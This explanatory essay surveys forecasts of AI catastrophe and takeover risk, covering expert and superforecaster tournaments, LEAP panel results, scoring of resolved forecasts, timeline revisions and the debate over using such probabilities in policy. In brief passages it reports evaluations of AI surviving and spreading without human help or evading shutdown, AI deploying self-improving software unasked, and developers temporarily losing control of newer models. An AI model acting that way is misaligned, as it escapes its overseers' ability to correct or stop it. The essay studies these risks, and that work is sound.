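The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could survive and spread without human help. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold but leave the median concerned participant's unchanged. Some in the concerned group thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would mean that good testing had caught the problem in time. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to about 23%.

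A pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how little this would achieve. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would say 0.22% and Yael 30.5%, and they would be 30.3 points apart. If not, they would be 19.2 points apart. Pooling their own forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of the finding, so the distance they should expect is

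0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer to the best question that 22 people could find in two months would be expected to bring them about one point closer. (Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the change on a logarithmic scale, which makes it 1.2 points, or about 5% of the original distance.)

This result is less gloomy than it sounds, because it averages over what people expect to happen. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now says 0.1%, she cannot consistently believe she has more than a one-in-ten chance of ever saying 1% or more. Confident people therefore expect their estimates to change little, but an expected change of 5% does not rule out a surprise that changes them a lot.

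Some answers would drive the groups further apart. The five researchers in the table included Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, who were both still publicly worried in autumn 2026. If fewer than three of the five have halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. In general, each side would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds, those people must have seen something important. They don't think participants were planning to follow the crowd.

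Several popular topics of public debate were almost useless as cruxes. Learning whether the American economy grows by 4% a year, or whether the US government requires testing before AI systems are released, would not change the median estimate in either group.

The answers were also unstable. One question was about two separate events before 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any such events. Presumably some had come to think that disasters on that scale would frighten governments into acting. Conditional forecasts that can change this much give a rough idea of how someone reasons, but they are a poor basis for precise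 calculations.

### Agreement about the longer run

The two sides were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected nearly all of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

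The two groups disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median date was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Some participants added that this displacement need not be bad, so neither date should be read as a forecast of hostile takeover.

The size of the disagreement also varied with the route to disaster. For AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, a factor of 600. For people using AI to wipe out humanity, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%. For a collapse in human wellbeing because people misuse AI, the sceptics gave the higher median, 4% against 2%. They were not especially confident that AI would turn out well, but they doubted that it would try to kill everyone and succeed this century.

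### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a much broader group every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complain that public debate about AI centers on bold claims that rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to prove wrong. Their panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

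The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under each of two scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

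| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. An overall estimate would lie between the two columns, depending on how likely each kind of progress is. Neither figure is the probability of a takeover, because the definition covers people using AI as a weapon as well as AI acting alone, and doesn't depend on who is in charge afterwards.

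The median expert saw a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert put AI's share at roughly 30%. Some respondents thought these shares were hard to define, because AI is becoming involved in so many other dangers that a catastrophe without it is difficult to imagine.

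The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters said 70%. This is the most quotable result, but it concerns a much smaller harm. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of one by then. They most often had in mind AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A single airliner crash caused by an AI fault could meet the threshold, so "experts expect an AI disaster" is a fair summary only if readers also learn how small the disaster could be.

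The public's median was only 35%, even though more than half of the Americans in the YouGov poll had said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The samples and time limits differ, but the comparison suggests that people answer more cautiously when they have to give a probability for a defined event.

### Precedent or theory?

Specialists and superforecasters may disagree because they reason differently. Superforecasters usually start from base rates and doubt long theoretical arguments. Many AI specialists think base rates are nearly useless for a technology without precedent, and argue from how such systems would work.

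If this is right, the two groups could agree about the near future and understand each other's arguments, yet still disagree about the risk. Tournament participants did often agree about short-run developments in AI. In the adversarial collaboration, each side understood the other's arguments, but they disagreed about many events before 2030, such as whether evaluators would find that AI could evade shutdown. Different ways of reasoning are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sceptics should also respond more to demonstrations than to theory, and their estimates fit this. A finding that AI can evade shutdown would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the sceptics'.

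One participant, under the alias Teshi, noticed that both sides were doing similar arithmetic on opposite outcomes. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, give each a modest probability, and multiply them to get a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. Both calculations can look careful, but the answer depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

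The concerned group used precedents too, pointing out that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals often died out. The sceptics' precedent was that the world usually changes slowly. So the groups don't divide cleanly into precedent and theory, and the division may partly be a result of the disagreement. As one reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument than saying it never has.

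Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failure to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough. This is a serious point, but it assumes that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to AI catastrophe. Most of the evidence for that skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions, so a good record does not always come with a low estimate of the risk.

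### Different expectations of AI progress

Superforecasters might be less worried simply because they expect weaker AI. This was partly true in 2022, when they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late. If this explanation is right, superforecasters should become more worried as they come to expect faster progress.

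The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. The survey also asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations. Both groups saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2028, and experts expected this in 2030.

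The LEAP catastrophe forecasts depend heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. The median expert gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, close to the 2.13% that superforecasters and the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament. In principle, two people who disagreed only about the pace of AI could have differed by about as much as those two groups did.

The pace of AI was one reason the 22 participants in 2023 disagreed, because the sceptics thought AI would take much longer to surpass humans in every relevant way. But it was far from the only reason, since the two groups still disagreed when they assumed the same dramatic progress. One crux was whether, by 2030, an AI would write and deploy, without being asked, software better than itself at writing AI. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30%, more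 than a hundred times the median sceptic's 0.21%.

On the LEAP question about 50 deaths, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts. This is an encouraging sign of convergence, but it does not show that the two groups agree about extinction. Two people can agree completely about accidents and cyberattacks while one thinks extinction is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

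### Trust in society's response

Sceptics may be less worried because they expect people to notice danger and deal with it. In the adversarial collaboration, they argued that developers would learn by trial and error and that governments would act if AI began to cause serious harm. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because societies decided against it or it cost too much. The concerned group put the chance at 4%.

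Sceptics don't consistently expect more regulation, as a simple version of this explanation would imply. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to undergo testing before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. On a separate question about AI regulation, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 50% against 36%. In 2026, the median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

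The groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether government action would work than about whether governments will act. A concerned person can expect many rules and still think none would restrain a system far more intelligent than the people enforcing them, while a sceptic can expect few rules because they think few will be needed.

LEAP respondents' written reasons fit this reading. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. But some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Asking both sides whether a warning would come in time, and whether people would act on it, is probably more useful than asking whether they "trust regulators".

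### Who becomes a specialist?

The last explanation is that the specialists were already unusually worried about AI before they entered the field or joined the study. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters, 51% against 19%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because spending months debating the end of the world is more unusual for a working scientist than for a habitual forecaster.

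Researchers recruited more broadly do not give much lower estimates than the tournament's specialists, as they should if selection explained most of the disagreement. The 2023 AI Impacts survey's median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment is not obviously lower than the tournament specialists' 3% for extinction alone, though the survey's low response rate makes it an imperfect check. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts about AI's progress and effects, which also suggests that working in the AI industry does not by itself produce unusual expectations.

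The way participants were chosen is a much better explanation for the extreme figures in the adversarial collaboration. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The organisers also noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part.

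Superforecasters are also a selected group. Expecting little change is often a winning strategy on short-run questions about world politics, but the habit could make them too slow to recognise a real break with the past. Specialists who have spent years among worried colleagues could have the opposite bias.

The reader who raised the problem of openness also proposed a test in which the institute would recruit a third group, such as academics and doctoral students who work on neither AI risk nor forecasting, and pay them to complete the whole tournament. If their estimates were close to the specialists', the superforecasters would look like the unusual group. The reader predicted that even this group would give high estimates, because people willing to sign up would also be unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers would therefore need to measure personality as well as risk estimates,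 and record who declined the invitation.

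## How accurate have past assessments been?

Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts of AI takeover, but many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters have underestimated it more than AI specialists have. From the 1950s to the 1980s, leading researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon. Neither record directly shows who is right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, the people who forecast the near future best did not differ noticeably from the others in their views of long-run risk.

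### The tournament questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Four of the questions measured AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave to each actual result.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
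| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists forecast the Olympiad result better than the superforecasters did, but still poorly. If the result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

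Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. One likely reason is that specialists were also more optimistic about climate technology, which progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when specialists had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when specialists had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. So specialists may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to progress fast, and AI happened to do so.

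Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions happened to favor the formulas somewhat, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

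The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. However, 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, would probably not have revealed a weak correlation. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

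### How researchers' dates have moved

The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys can't be checked yet, but they show how stable researchers' expectations are. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical in the first three surveys, so the answers can be compared. In 2016, researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, but a year later it was 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

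ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the jump. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but a date that moves 13 years in one year was never precise. The date also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date of 2116 when they asked about machines being able to do every human occupation instead of every task. An occupation is largely made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close.

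Mathematics has provided the clearest test so far. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems, each with a $1 million prize offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. Experts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed with the experts.

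In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. A quarter of the LEAP experts had given this at least an even chance of happening by 2030. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 did much worse, with a median forecast 28 years too late.

Even this result doesn't resolve every forecasting question about it. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 people in mid-2026. Its rules require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the official date will be later than the discovery. Anyone who scores old forecasts has to check such rules first.

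### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most thorough recent review is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of predictions with events. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what company leaders said would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

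Todd's forecasts, made as a member of the LEAP panel, were bolder than most. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person three hours. AI passed that mark in April.

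Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion in July.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the curves by making the natural assumption that a score rises by the same number of points each year. Low scores on hard tests often grow by a constant factor instead. On that trend, a score that rises from 5% to 10% in one year reaches 20% the next, not 15%.

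Forecasters did better on the consequences of AI. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Todd's only prediction that may prove too high is his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

The review is limited because Todd chose which predictions to grade, and some of his own were informal remarks. The misses are also less independent than they look, because a single unexpectedly fast trend would make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. If the older trend had returned in 2025, the same forecasters might have overestimated progress on most of these questions.

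### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes unusually specific forecasts and regularly revises them. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later, but many people took the title as the forecast.

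The scenario has held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes predicted to take ten months took about fifteen. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. The result again depends on the choice of average. Weighting each category of prediction equally gave 58–66%, while the median across individual predictions was 84%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

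Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it a "basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. That judgment came from one of his co-authors, as did the grading of *AI 2027*, so an independent check of both would be more convincing.

The group's dates moved back and forth within a year. At the beginning of 2026, newspapers reported that its members were delaying their forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who said that many other people were doing the same. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the coverage contained substantial errors. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had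 moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An "automated coder" is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

A much larger revision followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

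They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had also moved up its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift justified but overdue. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. But he put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

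His caution seems reasonable. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation is wrong. METR's estimate was for a single company, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these also rely on recent data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The group said it had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that its modelling might contain errors.

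These dates are all forecasts of capability, not takeover, so the autumn's revisions matter to the risk only if faster progress makes takeover more likely.

### What the panels expected

Scientific panels are harder to score than forecasters because they rarely give probabilities or dates. The 2009 AAAI panel doubted both that computers would begin designing more intelligent computers and that there would be a large-scale loss of control. It set no deadline for either, so strictly speaking neither doubt has been proved wrong. The first looks much weaker if METR is right that AI is already responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, even though people still direct the work. No comparable development has weakened the second.

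The Stanford panel of 2016 saw no imminent threat to humankind, and ten years later that has proved right by any ordinary meaning of "imminent". The panel's other statements look less accurate now. It expected no machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. AI agents now pursue a goal for hours at a time, but people usually supply the goal, so whether this prediction has failed depends on what "of their own" means. In 2018, Grosz and Stone called general-purpose AI science fiction. That was a fair description then, but by 2026 the International AI Safety Report was entirely about general-purpose AI.

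The most recent test is a February 2026 report in which Bengio and colleagues found that existing systems lacked the abilities that would enable loss of control. Later that year, developers temporarily lost control of several newer models. These incidents do not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, so they do not contradict its finding. But a reader who took the finding to mean that AI systems would stay where developers put them would have been surprised within six months.

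Panels' reassurances about the present have mostly been accurate, but they went out of date faster than most readers would have guessed. One of the few reassurances with a deadline came from the House of Lords committee in February 2024. It covered existential risks over three years, and that period is almost over. The committee will very probably be right, but so will nearly everyone else, since even someone who put the risk at 10% would expect the same outcome.

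### Predictions that came too soon

Pessimists about AI progress can point to a much longer list of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects some of the best known.

| Year | Who made it | Prediction | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 |
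| 1965 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" will probably exist | 2000 |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

These forecasters were experts. Simon, Newell and Minsky all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Good originated the idea of an intelligence explosion. They knew what their own programs could do but evidently not how much was still missing. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late.

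These examples should be interpreted with care. Good said only that his machine was "more probable than not", and one failure can't refute a probability of, say, 60%. Minsky said that the magazine that printed the 1970 prediction had misquoted him. And an archive that accepts only incorrect predictions can't show how often predictions fail. It leaves out a researcher who in 1970 correctly expected slow progress, or one who said that computers would never play good chess.

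Systematic studies avoid some of this selection. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A prediction 20 years out is close enough to be exciting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that both their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong.

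Public figures still predict larger AI advances, and earlier ones, than actually occur. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts, and only the one that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

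This is mostly compatible with Todd's conclusion, though it sounds like the opposite. The ledger tracks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, whereas Todd looked mainly at the typical answers of large groups. The two also score predictions differently, so one that comes true eight months late is a miss in the ledger and a slight overestimate in Todd's review. In any case, five forecasts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

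Extreme sceptics have not done better. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the claims of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. But a company's financial results are a poor guide to whether its technology works as advertised, let alone whether it is dangerous.

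Warnings about particular systems have failed too. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it for large-scale deception and abuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. The bots had drifted into repetitive gibberish because the researchers rewarded them for striking good bargains but not for using proper English. The researchers then adjusted the experiment.

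The GPT-2 warning was about misuse by people, and later models did make convincing fake text easy to produce. The defence that OpenAI was just early still deserves suspicion, since anyone whose warning has failed can use it. A fair rule, for Minsky and Simon as well as OpenAI, is to accept that defence only where the warning named a harm and a rough date in advance, and to count a missed date as at least a partial failure.

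### How much do these errors tell us about danger?

A tempting argument runs as follows. Superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress, so people should ignore their low estimates of the risk. The resolved tournament questions allow a rough test. On each of the four AI questions, specialists gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by

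2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1

But all four stem from a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to one result, the evidence is only two, three or four to one. That evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, and someone who predicted the speed correctly could still be wrong about what a fast-improving AI would do.

Speed does matter to the risk, and the LEAP catastrophe forecasts for 2100 show roughly how much. Suppose someone shares the median expert's figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, treats these as the only possibilities, and used to give rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall estimate was

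0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If the events of 2026 persuade her that rapid progress has a 75% chance, her estimate doubles to 8%. Even someone who switched from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would multiply their estimate by only five. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with estimates more than 150 times apart, so disagreement about the speed of progress can explain only a small part of that gap.

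The forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its test results. AI passed the tests much sooner than expected, yet employment and output barely moved, and hospitals still train radiologists. Takeover would also be an effect of AI, so it might lag behind test scores in the same way. But the economic effects are slow largely because companies take time to adopt new technology, and an AI system seizing power would not have to wait for them to adopt it.

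These errors should count equally in both directions. If predicting progress too late counts against the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, then predicting it too early counts against the estimates of 10% or more from Hinton, Amodei and Musk. The tournament's near-zero correlations suggest giving both kinds of error little weight. The formula that extended current trends did as well as anyone on the questions that have resolved, but it can't be used to forecast takeover, which has no trend to extend.

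## Can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

No AI system has taken power from a government, so nobody can work out the risk of a takeover by counting past cases. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that published probabilities of human extinction from AI should play no part in policy. They have good reasons, since nobody can check the figures and, in one survey, asking the question differently lowered the typical answer by a factor of about 600,000. But a government that ignores the figures still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger, and that decision implies some rough probability even if nobody writes it down.

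### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that a government should be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom. Stopping companies from releasing AI models openly leaves the companies and their users worse off, and "a forecaster said 10%" isn't enough to justify that. The forecaster would have to support the figure with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has any of these for extinction caused by AI.

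The set of past cases that a forecaster counts is called the reference class. In car insurance, choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been unprecedented but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main questions a forecaster needs to answer, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether anyone will lose control of it.

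A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier, and their estimates don't address whether people could control such an AI. Two years after the essay, Jackson and colleagues still found few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios. Experts disagreed about how the scenarios would unfold and what numbers to put in them.

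That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A good record on other subjects doesn't show whom to believe. If someone who had predicted several elections correctly said that aliens would land within a year, few people would prepare for it.

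Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because giving a high estimate can show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they choose not to examine this possibility because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but estimating the size of the risk requires looking for errors in both directions.

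### What happens without a number

Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, replies that people making decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to deserve one. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares risk estimates to the inflation forecasts that economists have collected since the 1960s. Such figures may be wrong, but they show how much people disagree and whether opinion is changing.

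Narayanan and Kapoor can't entirely avoid numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which suggests that their own threshold is around 0.015%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that anyone who thinks the risk is too uncertain to estimate should also hesitate to say which policies would raise it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and it may be right, but it needs evidence just as a 10% estimate does.

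They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked that the policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Some policies, such as better security at AI companies, might pass both tests. But some measures with large drawbacks, such as a long halt to development, would be worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, so officials have to judge how large it is.

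Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its death toll doesn't solve the problem. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.01% chance equals 800,000. With so many potential victims, the calculation can justify drastic action even when the probability is little better than a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

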